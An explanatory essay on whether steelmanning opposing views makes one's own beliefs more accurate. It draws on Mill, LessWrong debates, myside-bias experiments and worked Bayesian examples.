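# Does steelmanning make your own beliefs more rational?

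## The steelman exercise and what would count as improving a belief

Steelmanning means building, in good faith, the strongest version one can of a position one rejects, and engaging with that version instead of a weaker one. The name plays on the straw man, the fallacy of refuting a weak or distorted version of an opponent's position. People recommend steelmanning because it is fair to the other side and makes for better arguments. They also recommend it because building the best case against one's own view is supposed to make one's beliefs fit the evidence better. Whether it does is a question about psychology, and one can accept the first two reasons without accepting this one.

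Psychologists have rarely tested steelmanning under that name. They have mostly tested related exercises, such as listing reasons why one might be wrong or writing an essay for an assigned side, and they have measured quite different outcomes. Interpreting their evidence requires checking which exercise people did and which outcome changed.

### Straw men and steel men

*Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) surveys three forms of the straw man. In the plain straw man, the critic distorts what the opponent said. In the weak man, the critic defeats the weakest argument the other side actually made and treats this as defeating the whole side. In the hollow man, the critic attacks an argument that nobody made. Aikin and Casey add the "iron man", their term for strengthening an opponent's argument when one shouldn't, so on their account improving the other side's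 case is not always a virtue.

LessWrong's *Steelmanning*, an entry on the online forum where much of the discussion took place, defines steelmanning as constructing the strongest possible version of a view, an opinion or an argument. This definition covers two different exercises. People often argue badly for true conclusions, so one can either repair an opponent's argument or replace it with a better one for the same conclusion. For someone who wants to know whether the conclusion is true, the better argument matters more, whoever thought of it.

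"Strongest" is ambiguous too. *Avoiding toxic charity in argumentation* (Stevens, 2025) distinguishes egocentric charity, which makes an argument strong from the interpreter's point of view, from emic charity, which makes it strong from the arguer's. For example, a vegetarian building the case for eating meat may include a point about nutrition that she finds hard to answer, but leave out the appeal to family tradition that many meat-eaters would put first. Stevens argues for a "complex" charity that satisfies both points of view.

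### The exercise, step by step

Ruth, an invented town councillor, is 90% confident that a lower speed limit in the town centre would not reduce injuries. To steelman the opposite view, she would do the following.

1. State the view as its holders would. Supporters say that drivers slow down a little, that a small drop in speed makes a crash much less harmful, and that the centre is full of people on foot.
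2. Repair the weak points. If a supporter claimed that the limit would end all accidents, Ruth replaces this with the more defensible claim that it would make serious ones rarer.
3. Add the best evidence, including evidence that the supporters she knows have never mentioned.
4. Compare the result with her own case, holding both to the same standard.
5. Revise her confidence, by as much as the comparison warrants.

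Probability theory gives a rule for the last step. Ruth's 90% amounts to odds of 9 to 1 against the limit working. Suppose she finds a trial from a similar town and judges its result three times as likely if such limits work as if they do not. Her odds should fall to 9 to 3, which is 75% confidence. If she had already taken the trial into account, she should not adjust her odds for it again, however well she now phrases it. A thorough search that finds no good evidence for the limit can justify more confidence in her view, if such evidence would probably have turned up had the limit worked. So an honest steelman can leave a person less sure, equally sure or surer than before, and the direction of the change alone does not show whether she did it well.

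### Where the idea came from

Philosophers had two principles of charity long before anyone spoke of steelmen. In the philosophy of language, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson asked how to understand a speaker whose language and beliefs are both unknown. Their answer, roughly, was to assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious things. In the study of argument, charity means preferring the reading that yields the best argument when a passage allows several. Textbooks defend this practice as fair to the arguer and useful for finding the strongest relevant reasons.

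A charitable reader usually tries only to work out what the arguer meant. A commenter under the LessWrong post *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* described this as looking past ambiguities, slips of the tongue and inessential mistakes to find what the person wanted to say. A steelman may also include evidence and arguments that the opponent never had in mind.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a more demanding procedure in his 2013 book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, crediting it to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes the first rule, which is to restate the opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic then lists points of agreement and mentions anything learned from the opponent. In the version on EMCrit's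 *Anatol Rapoport's Rules*, the critic may rebut only after these steps. EMCrit likens the first rule to steelmanning, but Rapoport's rule lets the opponent decide whether the restatement is good enough, while someone who builds a steelman in private judges it herself.

The word came later than the idea. The online dictionary Word Spy, in its entry *steel man*, traces the term to a joke on a sceptics' forum in August 2003 about a straw man so big and strong that he would soon turn into a steel man. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, advised readers who cared about producing truth to fix their opponents' arguments for them, but he didn't use the word. An early definition appeared on LessWrong on 24 October 2011. *Better Disagreement* (Muehlhauser, 2011) presented the essayist Paul Graham's ladder of ways to disagree, which runs from name-calling up to refuting the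 central point. It credited Kaas's blog with adding a top rung, "Improve the Argument, then Refute Its Central Point", and noted in a footnote that people "sometimes" called the improved argument a steel man. That wording implies that the term was already in use, so it may have been coined before 2011. Word Spy's first example of the verb "steelmanning" is from December 2012, and Merriam-Webster's entry *steelman* dates the coinage to the second decade of this century.

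The rung that Kaas added ends in a refutation, with no step for changing one's mind. One of Merriam-Webster's usage examples, from a Reddit user, follows the same pattern of building the strongest opposing argument and then attacking it to strengthen one's own position. A commenter under *Better Disagreement* saw a different purpose, which was that the steelman might force its builder to change her mind. Only this self-critical version could obviously improve anyone's beliefs.

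### Neighbouring exercises

The closest idea to steelmanning in the online literature is the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on Econlib (2011). It is named after Alan Turing's test, which measures whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. To test this, Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question them for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then take the same test among five libertarians.

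Passing such a test and building a steelman can require different arguments. When Brand and colleagues turned Caplan's idea into an experiment, they asked people what reasons someone on the other side might give. They deliberately did not ask for the best reason. An argument passed if real holders of the view agreed with it at least as much as with arguments from their own side. A popular but poor reason does well on that criterion, and a strong but unfamiliar one may fail. Writers disagree about which exercise should take priority: Bensinger (2022) favors passing the test in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, while Davis (2024) favors steelmanning in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*.

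| Exercise | What it asks of a person | Resemblance to a steelman |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological Turing Test | State an opposing view so well that judges take you for someone who holds it | Close on understanding the view. It does not ask for repairs, new evidence or any revision of one's own belief |
| Devil's advocacy | Argue against a view because the role requires it, whatever you believe | Moderate. The advocate looks for objections, but may settle for weak ones and need not take them seriously |
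| Considering the opposite | Think of reasons why your judgment might be wrong, or of how you would have judged had the evidence pointed the other way | Close in purpose, since the target is one's own judgment. Often brief, with no full opposing case |
| Perspective-taking | Imagine how a matter looks to another person, without asking them | Distant. It may yield feelings and motives and no argument at all |
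| Essay or debate for an assigned side | Make a persuasive case for the side you are given | Close when the side is one you reject. The aim is to persuade, and nobody requires a comparison afterwards |

The name of an exercise is a poor guide to what people did in an experiment. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) uses Caplan's label for an intervention in which 203 people argued either their own side or the opposite one, in writing or in a debate. In the table's terms, they were arguing for an assigned side.

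### The biases it is meant to correct

Advocates of steelmanning think that people, by default, judge their own side too leniently. Psychologists have three overlapping terms for this. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Myside bias is the tendency to find, generate and favour reasons for one's own side. Biased assimilation is narrower and concerns how people judge the evidence they are given, accepting what supports their view and looking for flaws in what opposes it.

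Ruth can show all of them in one evening. She drives through the centre every day and would hate to go slower, so she wants the lower limit to be useless and reasons toward that conclusion. Asked to list considerations, she writes six against the limit and one for it, which is myside bias. She then reads reports from two towns that used the same method over the same period. One found no change in injuries, and she accepts it without objection. The other found a drop, and she notices that it covers only a year, that the winter was mild and that the town is smaller than hers. Each complaint may be sound, but the first report also covers only a year, and she did not mind. This is biased assimilation, and the test is whether she would have raised the same complaints if the results had been swapped.

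Unequal scrutiny is sometimes justified. If a report claimed that a new road sign had ended all crashes overnight, Ruth would be right to suspect an error, because she has a lot of earlier evidence about road signs. She would be biased if she were more suspicious than that evidence supports, or if her suspicion depended on what she wanted to be true. It can be hard for an observer to tell justified suspicion from bias.

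### What would count as an improvement

Writers who say that an exercise made people "more reasonable" may mean that the people's opinions became more moderate, closer to the middle of the scale or to 50% confidence. They may mean that people weighed evidence more fairly, applying the same standards to an item whichever side it helped. They may also mean that people became better calibrated, so that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Of the claims a well-calibrated person holds at 80% confidence, about 80% turn out true. Or they may mean that people became more accurate, with beliefs or estimates closer to the truth.

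Moderation is the easiest of these to observe in a survey, but the least reliable guide to the rest. Suppose a father is 97% confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism, and he spends an evening building the strongest opposing case he can. The case is that parents have described their child changing soon after the injection, that the first signs of autism often appear at about the age of vaccination, and that officials have been wrong about medicines before. Afterwards he is only 70% confident. Large studies have looked for the link and not found it, so his belief was 3 points from the truth and is now 30 points away. He has become more moderate and less accurate. A neighbour who moved from 60% to 97% after reading those studies has become less moderate and more accurate.

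Disagreement between two people also doesn't show that either has reasoned badly. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of belief change in online dialogue, interprets its findings as support for the view that polarisation can emerge from rational inference when people's prior beliefs are entangled. If I trust a newspaper and you think it dishonest, the same article may reasonably push our views further apart. An exercise that pulls everyone towards the centre could therefore undo sound reasoning as well as bias.

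Fair weighing, calibration and accuracy are all epistemic goods, but a person can have one without another. A juror may weigh every exhibit fairly and still reach the wrong verdict because a witness lied convincingly, and a prejudiced juror may be right by luck. Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, so a single judgment can't show whether someone is calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. A colleague who says 90% before most wet days and 5% before most dry ones is more accurate, even if her percentages are slightly off.

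Experimenters often measure a fifth outcome, warmth towards opponents. Warmth has social value, but liking someone more does not make one's beliefs about the disputed issue more rational. Correcting a false belief that one's opponents are stupid or wicked would make one's beliefs more accurate, but only about people. Brand and colleagues found that those who passed their Ideological Turing Test were less likely to rate opponents as ignorant, irrational or immoral. They note that the link could run either way, since people who already think well of their opponents may try harder to state their reasons. Gamba and colleagues measured animosity and opinion separately. Among people who wrote for the opposite side, animosity fell sharply but the drop had faded by a follow-up about two weeks later, while the shift in their stance on the issue persisted. Neither measure shows whether the new stance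 fitted the evidence better than the old one.

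## The case that arguing the other side corrects one's own bias

People usually know the reasons for their own side much better than the reasons against it. John Stuart Mill argued in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that this leaves them unable to say why the other side is wrong. Later writers turned his point into advice on how to hold true beliefs.

### Mill on knowing only one side

Mill argues that someone who has never met the objections to a true belief holds it as a prejudice, and would hold it just as firmly if it were false. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a student can learn geometry from the proofs alone because there is nothing to say for the wrong side. On other subjects, finding the truth means weighing conflicting reasons. Even in science, someone who believes that the earth goes round the sun must be able to say why the older theory fails. In morals,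 religion and politics, he estimates, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals.

Mill recommends the habit of the Roman orator Cicero, who studied his adversary's case at least as hard as his own. Cicero did it to win in court, and Mill thinks anyone who wants the truth should copy him: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." A person's reasons may be good, and perhaps nobody has refuted them. But if he can't refute the opposing reasons, and doesn't even know what they are, he has no ground for preferring either opinion and ought to suspend judgment.

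Mill adds a condition that modern advice often leaves out. People must hear the opposing arguments from those who believe them and "do their very utmost for them", not just from their own teachers, who present the arguments together with refutations. Mill would therefore send Ruth, the councillor who doubts that a lower speed limit would reduce injuries, to talk to its supporters before she wrote their case herself. He tells people to imagine opponents only where an important truth has none left, and then to supply them with the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. For such cases he wished that teachers had some "contrivance" to make the difficulties feel as pressing as if a dissenter were trying to convert the learner. He thought Plato's dialogues had once served this purpose, and that the disputations of medieval schools had done so less well. A steelman built in private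 is a contrivance of this kind, so Mill would rank it below hearing from real opponents.

He also considers the counterargument that ordinary people can leave objections to experts. Mill replies that the experts must then face the objections in their most puzzling form, and that nobody can know an answer is satisfactory if the objectors can't dispute it. This is a good argument for free discussion but a weaker one for everyone building the opposing case themselves. The father who is 97% confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism probably can't answer every claim made against it. He is following authority, as Mill would say, but the authority is reliable and his belief is accurate. Mill shows that people need the other side's case to understand their own opinions, but whether they need it to hold accurate ones depends on how good the available authorities are.

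### Mending the argument before answering it

In 2008 Steven Kaas advised people who want to find the truth to fix their opponents' arguments for them. People who want to be on the right side of a dispute, he wrote, refute those arguments instead. He said you must fight both the creature in front of you and "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse". Kaas gave no further argument in that passage, but people often argue badly for true conclusions, so an opponent's conclusion may still be true after you have refuted his argument.

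In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack M. Davis replies to Bensinger's view that steelmanning is only occasionally useful. Davis imagines a "selfish seeker of truth" who has no interest in being generous to anyone. This person would still want to fix a flawed criticism of his ideas, because the fixed version may expose a real weakness in them, while rebutting the original would teach him nothing. Davis compares this to writing software, where a programmer often accepts a colleague's suggested improvement with changes of his own. Each notices flaws that the other has missed, and the practice is so ordinary that programmers have no name for it.

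The comparison makes steelmanning look a little better than it is. A programmer can run the revised code to see whether it works, but Ruth can't test her improved argument about speed limits that way. Davis concedes part of this when he says that people may think they are improving an argument when they are making it worse. He says they should try an Ideological Turing Test first, though he regards needing one as a sign that the discussion has gone wrong.

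Davis also asks less of people than Mill does. He admits that he couldn't pass such a test for believers in extrasensory perception, but he doesn't mind, because he already has strong reasons to doubt that it exists and little time. By Mill's standard, he doesn't know his own side of that question. Davis's truth-seeker repairs the arguments he encounters but need not look for the best case for every view he rejects.

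A commenter under Davis's post suggested using steelmanning to evaluate positions and the Ideological Turing Test to understand people. Finding the strongest arguments for and against a claim is a basic part of working out whether it is true, but to persuade or negotiate with someone, you need to know what they actually think.

Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, says that the person building the steelman decides which version is strongest, since that is the person trying to learn something. In Addison's example, a friend recommends a dog to someone who is sad but doesn't much like dogs. The friend talks mostly about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to him. But she also mentions that her dog lies beside her and makes the house feel less empty, and he concludes that he should get a cat. A faithful summary of the friend's view might have put the joy first and missed the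 part that was useful to him. Addison is deliberately adopting what Stevens calls egocentric charity. Addison recommends trying to understand the other person's real view during the conversation and steelmanning afterwards, but admits to often skipping the harder work of understanding the other person and missing some knowledge as a result.

### Four premises

None of these writers sets out everything that has to be true for the exercise to correct a bias. It takes four premises:

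1. Left to themselves, people think of too few reasons against their own view.
2. They can think of more when something prompts them to.
3. The additional reasons carry real evidential weight.
4. People then revise their confidence in proportion to that weight.

Suppose a student starts out undecided on a question, and each independent reason doubles the odds in favour of its side. She thinks of four reasons for "yes" and one for "no". The three extra reasons for "yes" give odds of 8 to 1, or 89% confidence. A friend then asks what else could be said for "no", and the student thinks of two more reasons of the same strength. "Yes" now has only one extra reason, so the odds fall to 2 to 1 and her confidence falls to 67%.

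She should have stayed at 89% if the two additions merely restate her earlier objection, but if they are sound and she dismisses them, staying at 89% leaves her overconfident. And if her original list had been balanced, asking her for reasons on only one side could have unbalanced it. The exercise can therefore be expected to help only people whose reasons were one-sided to begin with.

### How few opposing reasons people think of

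Much of the evidence that people start out favoring their own side goes back to experiments that David Perkins and colleagues ran at the Harvard Graduate School of Education in the 1980s. *Learning to reason* (Perkins, 2019) reports twelve of them. It is a lightly edited version of a 1986 report to the US National Institute of Education. The journal's editor published it for its historical importance and thinks it may contain the first use of the term "myside bias".

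In one experiment, 20 high-school students gave a snap judgment on a social or political question, then had 15 minutes to list their thoughts. The researchers chose issues on which common knowledge supplies plenty of arguments for both sides, and told the students to show what it means to think well about the issue, not to persuade anyone. On average, the students produced 3.45 arguments for their own side and 0.73 for the other. Lack of time doesn't explain the gap, because they stopped after about ten minutes and all but one said they had had enough time.

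People argue both sides more evenly on questions they are struggling to decide. Perkins's group recruited 39 adults who were facing a major decision, such as one about work, health or family. On that decision they gave an average of 4.7 arguments for the side they favoured and 4.0 for the other. On whether to freeze nuclear arsenals, the same people gave 2.5 and 1.4. They estimated that they had spent 125 hours thinking about the personal decision, and Perkins points out that he had selected people who were having trouble deciding. So people may neglect opposing reasons most when they already feel sure.

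Showing people both sides doesn't stop them from favouring their own. Ban, Mahmud and Osman (2026), in *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, gave 57 students at a Chinese college two passages of nearly equal length, one defending genetically modified food and one attacking it, and tracked their eyes. The students spent more of their time on the passage that agreed with them and returned to it more often. When asked for arguments afterwards, they gave more for their own side. The eye-tracking result is less secure than the result on arguments. The passage defending modified food was always on the left of the page, so if most students favoured modified food, a habit of looking left would look like bias. The researchers also note that looking at a passage for longer doesn't show agreement with it.

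Perkins found that students who scored higher on a short intelligence test gave more arguments for their own side (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match) but no more for the other side (−0.18, indistinguishable from zero in so small a group). The pattern recurred among 99 college, graduate and law students (0.37 and −0.08) but not among 36 other high-school students, and Perkins had no explanation for the exception.

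Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the later research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of a person's myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In an experiment by Stanovich and West, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash, and 78.4% of them wanted the United States to ban it. A second group read the same statistic about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among students above the median in intelligence as among those below it. Stanovich and West also studied 15 policy questions on which people's circumstances influenced their beliefs. Smokers, for example, played down the harm of second-hand smoke. The more able half of participants showed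 no less bias on any of the 15 questions. Most of these participants were university students, whose narrow range of ability tends to hide correlations. Still, Stanovich and his colleagues note that several of the correlations between bias and intelligence were zero, not merely low.

Their explanation helps the case for steelmanning. Intelligence does protect people from a related error when the instructions warn them about it. One example uses the argument that everything smoked is good for your health and cigarettes are smoked, so cigarettes are good for your health. When told to judge only whether the conclusion follows, more intelligent people are better at ignoring what they know about smoking. In ordinary disputes nobody gives that instruction, and intelligent people are no more likely than others to give it to themselves. Deciding to steelman could supply it.

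It may not be enough, though, where people care about the answer. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) discusses a questionnaire on open-mindedness, with items such as "A person should always consider new information". People who score high on it avoid most other thinking errors more often, but they don't show less myside bias. Stanovich and Toplak suspect that the bias attaches to convictions, meaning beliefs that people are emotionally invested in and that no observation could easily settle. For example, you would accept a claim that roses on another planet are always brown, but you would start to argue if told that its inhabitants think left-handed people morally inferior. If Stanovich and Toplak are right, detachment is hardest on the questions for which people recommend steelmanning.

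Other traits may matter more than general ability. Ban and colleagues found less bias among students who knew more about the topic and had more developed beliefs about how science justifies its claims. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024) calls the results on analytic thinking and scientific literacy contradictory.

### What a prompt adds

After Perkins's 20 students had listed their arguments, an interviewer used a series of general questions to ask each of them for more, including arguments for the other side. The interviewer gave no hints about the issue itself. The students came up with an average of 4.9 more arguments for the side they rejected, which brought that side's share of all their arguments to 45%.

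Simply asking for both sides had a much smaller effect. Another 20 students wrote about one issue in the usual way, then about a second issue with instructions to give as many reasons as possible on both sides. The average number of arguments for the other side rose from 0.8 to 2.0. Some of these students may have been short of time, and they worked in writing, without an interviewer.

Perkins also tested students before and after whole courses. Students in a debate class practised arguing whichever side they drew, sometimes both in a single weekend, and their teacher stressed looking at both. Surprisingly, after two semesters they gave more arguments for their own side but no more for the other. Perkins's team also designed a four-week course with exercises in finding reasons against one's own position, and it roughly doubled the number of arguments students gave for the other side.

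| What the students did | Own-side arguments at first | Change | Other-side arguments at first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided interview | 3.5 | +3.8 | 0.7 | +4.9 |
| Plain request for both sides | 3.1 | −0.6 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Four-week reasoning course | 2.6 | +0.4 | 1.2 | +1.1 |
| Two semesters of debate | 2.7 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

These groups were small and differed in other ways, so the rows allow only a rough comparison. They do support the premise that people can find more opposing reasons than they volunteer. But the exercise covers only the first steps of a steelman. The students listed reasons from memory, and the researchers mainly counted arguments. The students didn't have to repair a weak argument, look up evidence or build a case that a supporter would recognise. Someone working alone who decides to consider the other side is also more like the students who got a plain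 request than those who had an interviewer.

### A game of solitaire

*Steelman solitaire*, a method that its inventor first described on a blog and later on LessWrong, is one attempt to replace the interviewer with a structure. The player argues with herself in a program for making nested outlines. Under a claim she writes the strongest argument against it, under that the strongest reply, and so on. *Steelman solitaire* uses the question of whether to buy organic food, which might begin like this:

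- Claim: I needn't buy organic food, because people buy it only out of a mistaken belief that natural things are better.
  - Monopoly argument: monopolies are dangerous, and if the company Monsanto had one over food the results could be disastrous. That is a reason to buy organic, whatever most buyers think.
    - Reply: buying organic may do nothing to break the monopoly.
    - Reply: Monsanto may not have a monopoly, since several organisations may own different gene edits.

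In the next round, the player might answer that a few large firms can abuse their power without any of them being a monopolist. She gives each argument a short name so she can see them all at once. When one fails, she marks it as resolved and notes which argument beat it. She looks first for objections that could quickly refute a whole branch. She stops when she runs out of replies or is convinced one way or the other.

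A commenter compared this to chess, where beginners choose moves that work only if the opponent plays along. The outline guards against the similar mistake of stopping at the first good counter-argument, whichever side it favours. In the organic example, it also turns a vague disagreement into a question one can look up, namely who owns what in the seed business. The inventor thinks the method leads to more accurate beliefs, partly because a player who changes her mind alone doesn't lose face. The inventor bases this on personal experience, not on a test. The player also argues both sides herself and decides when an argument has lost.

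### Where the dispute lies

Critics of steelmanning can accept that people neglect the other side and can be led to give more reasons for it. The dispute is over whether those extra reasons are any good and whether people weigh them fairly.

Perkins has a little evidence on the quality of the reasons. He had the students pick their two strongest arguments for each side. On average, 1.55 of the two for the other side came from the interview, compared with 0.38 for their own side. But the students had started with only 0.73 other-side arguments each on average, so at least 1.27 of the two had to come from the interview, however poor they were. The 1.55 is therefore weak evidence that prompting turned up the best opposing reasons.

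It is also unclear which reasons count as new. The students drew on everyday knowledge, so a reason that a student had never put into words may still have influenced her snap judgment. Only a reason that had not influenced it should lower her confidence now, and counting arguments can't show which reasons those are.

The students' opinions changed much less than their lists did. Three of the 20 switched sides. Among those who didn't, four became more confident, one became less confident, and the rest reported the same confidence as before. Intelligent students were the least inclined to change their minds. Perkins thought that how people get from a balanced list to a final opinion needed separate research, and the 1984 experiments on considering the opposite had already begun to examine how people weigh evidence after being prompted to do so. His questions had no agreed answers, so the students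 who kept their positions may have been stubborn, or they may have correctly judged that the new reasons were weak.

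## The case that it teaches rationalisation or misses the real opposing view

Critics of steelmanning make two complaints. One is that a clever person can find reasons for almost anything, so finding them on demand proves little. The other is that the case people build for the other side is often not the one that side makes.

### Arguments for chocolate cake

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, complained in June 2008 that people can argue for anything. He was criticising devil's advocacy, since hardly anyone used the word "steelman" yet. He was responding to the philosopher Michael Ruse, who had accused the biologist Richard Dawkins of "moral rigidity". *[SEQ RERUN] Against Devil's Advocacy*, a later LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky's post, quotes Ruse as saying he plays devil's advocate partly "to see how far a position can be pushed before it collapses".

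As a boy, Yudkowsky learned from his father that a claim can be hard to disprove and still have nothing in its favour, such as the claim that a foot-wide chocolate cake is floating in the asteroid belt. He looked for an argument for the cake anyway and immediately found one. He reasoned that the cake is such a well-known example of a bad hypothesis that, if anyone ever invents a time machine, a prankster will go back and put one there. He still didn't believe in the cake, but he concluded that his mind could produce an argument for any claim, and that doing so was a game he shouldn't confuse with thinking. He decided that real thinking can force you to accept an answer you don't like.

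He doubts devil's advocacy for two reasons. If you could argue equally well for either side, you learn nothing about which is right by arguing for one. He also thinks that sophisticated people avoid, without noticing, any opposing argument that makes them nervous, and then congratulate themselves on having done their duty. Ruth could fill a page in favour of the speed limit without looking up the one trial she is afraid of. Someone with real doubts will investigate the other position because it might be true, so she doesn't need to play a role.

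Yudkowsky offers no data on how often people avoid the threatening arguments. He allows that devil's advocacy may help students who have never looked for arguments on both sides. But he would rather teach them that every policy has several consequences, so they should expect good arguments against policies they like. One reader replied that a mechanical rule of looking for contrary evidence might help someone who is only slightly stuck in a belief, even if it does nothing for a person with an elaborate defence.

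In the later thread, a commenter gave a more practical reply, imagining a car buyer who is drawn to one model by feel. When he makes himself argue for another, he notices that it costs $2,000 less and is much more reliable. Someone answered that if the buyer is unsure, this is just a sensible look at the alternatives, not devil's advocacy. If so, the two sides agree about what an unsure person should do but disagree about whether the exercise can create doubt in someone who has none. Another commenter pressed Yudkowsky on this, asking "How do you know until you honestly try?" after he wrote that he couldn't argue effectively for the idea that no mind could be much stronger than a human one, because he didn't believe it.

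Yudkowsky's own remedy is a more serious effort, which *Crisis of Faith* (2008) describes as a desperate attempt to find out whether one should give up a belief. It lists signs that a belief may need this: the person has held it for a long time, knows the standard objections and answers, has spent money on it or publicly declared it, would find it painful to lose, or has made it part of their personality. Yudkowsky adds that none of these signs disproves the belief, and that they apply to Dawkins's belief in evolution too. People can use the signs to choose which beliefs to examine, but they could also perform this exercise without seriously questioning the belief.

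### Starting from the conclusion

Yudkowsky had already explained why reasons gathered for a fixed conclusion are poor evidence for it. *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs, such as a blue stamp, make a box more likely to be the one with the diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond. He then fills the page with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. A curious person instead lists the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and only then writes that B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

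Everything on both pages may be true. But the arguer's conclusion depends on who paid him, not on where the diamond is, and nothing he writes above it can change that.

Someone building a steelman can make the same mistake while doing honest research. Suppose twenty towns have tried the speed limit Ruth opposes. If such limits work, each town has a 50% chance of reporting a clear drop in injuries. If they don't, each has a 10% chance of reporting one by luck, independently of the others. Ruth gives the limit a 10% chance of working. If she picks one town at random and finds a clear drop, she should raise her estimate to 36%, because that result is five times as likely if limits work as if they don't.

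Now suppose she searches all twenty for a clear drop to put in her steelman. She will almost certainly find one if limits work, but she has an 88% chance of finding one even if they don't. The same report should therefore raise her confidence that limits work from 10% to only about 11%. To learn more, she has to count how many of the twenty reported a drop.

Steelmanners have a good answer to this. Ruth's original case against the limit may also have come from a one-sided search. If so, searching for the other side's arguments can find what she left out. Two clever arguers working for different owners may between them list every sign on both boxes. The discussion of *Against the Bottom Line*, a LessWrong reply to Yudkowsky's essay, adds that people always reach a conclusion by some method, and what matters is how good the method is. A person can begin with a candidate conclusion if she then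 explores the arguments properly. But someone who isn't paid by either owner still has to combine the two arguers' pages.

### How much a convincing case proves

The value of a successful steelman depends on how hard it is to build one for a false view. Suppose you give the opposing view a 10% chance of being true, and then manage to build a convincing case for it. If you had a 90% chance of managing this were the view true and an 80% chance were it false, your new probability should be

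(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81, or about 11%.

If the two chances were 60% and 10%, it should be 0.06 / 0.15, or 40%. The important number is the ratio between the two chances, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It is barely above 1 for the first person and exactly 6 for the second.

| Chance of building a convincing case if the view is true | Chance if the view is false | Belief in the view after success | Belief in the view after failure |
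|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The top row describes the boy with the chocolate cake, who can argue for anything and learns nothing from it. The person in the middle row learns more from failing to argue for the opposing view than from succeeding. Success raises the odds on that view by only an eighth, while failure halves them, because someone so fluent can usually find something to say.

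A mathematician in the *[SEQ RERUN]* thread described testing a statement that seems false by assuming it is true and trying to derive a contradiction. If none appears, the statement becomes slightly more probable. Nobody can validly derive a contradiction from a true statement, however clever or fluent they are. Ordinary disputes don't have such a strict test, and the person building a case decides whether it is convincing.

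Knowing a subject makes false views about it harder to argue for. Yudkowsky's *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008) contrasts a creationist, for whom intelligent design and natural selection may be like rival sports teams, with a biologist, who would have to lie about almost every part of an organism to argue plausibly that it was designed. So a biologist who tried to steelman intelligent design and found an honest, convincing case would have learned something important, while a newcomer who found one would have learned very little. Steelmanning is therefore most informative for people who already know the subject well, although others may have more errors to correct.

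Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described what it is like to lack that knowledge in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's book of fringe ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't see how he had ever believed it. The replies to those rebuttals convinced him too, and he went back and forth like this for several rounds. He stopped after reading other cranks, whose theories contradicted one another even though each seemed practically proven. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to trust the professional historians even when he couldn't answer a fringe argument.

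This follows from the arithmetic, though it sounds closed-minded. If false arguments seem as convincing to you as true ones, how convincing an argument seems shouldn't change your mind. Similarly, the father who built a case against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could have done so whether or not it causes autism, so writing the case shouldn't have lowered his confidence in the vaccine. But Alexander's policy is only as good as the authorities you trust. Someone who grew up trusting Velikovsky could use it to ignore the historians.

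One reader thought Alexander's example was unusual, because most questions people meet are less ambiguous and easier to check. In this reader's view, people find convincing arguments for both right and wrong positions mainly on distant, abstract subjects. That limits the objection, but many of the political and moral disputes for which people recommend steelmanning are also distant and abstract.

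The calculation also treats the steelman as a test that one passes or fails, which leaves out the separate weight of each fact in a real steelman. If Ruth finds a good trial she had never heard of, she should take it into account, allowing for how she searched, but she should give little weight to how persuasive her page is as a whole.

### Practising on known falsehoods

In 2025 Yudkowsky described a use for the skill he had warned against, in response to an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Buterin asks how easily people can abuse a style of argument to justify what they have already decided for other reasons. He compares resistance to this abuse with falsifiability in science, because arguments that can justify anything imply nothing.

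Yudkowsky replied that the point applies well beyond ethics. As a child he had practised rationalising ridiculous factual claims, and he taught himself to avoid any way of thinking that led him to a false conclusion. One of his examples is to argue that a saltshaker is Jesus Christ, perhaps because a human body contains so many atoms that some of those in Jesus's body must now be in the saltshaker. The reader is then supposed to notice how they reached that conclusion and never think that way again. Buterin thought that people are under the most pressure to produce such arguments in ethics. Yudkowsky answered that ethics is a harder place to practise because it is less clear which claims are false, so a child should begin with facts.

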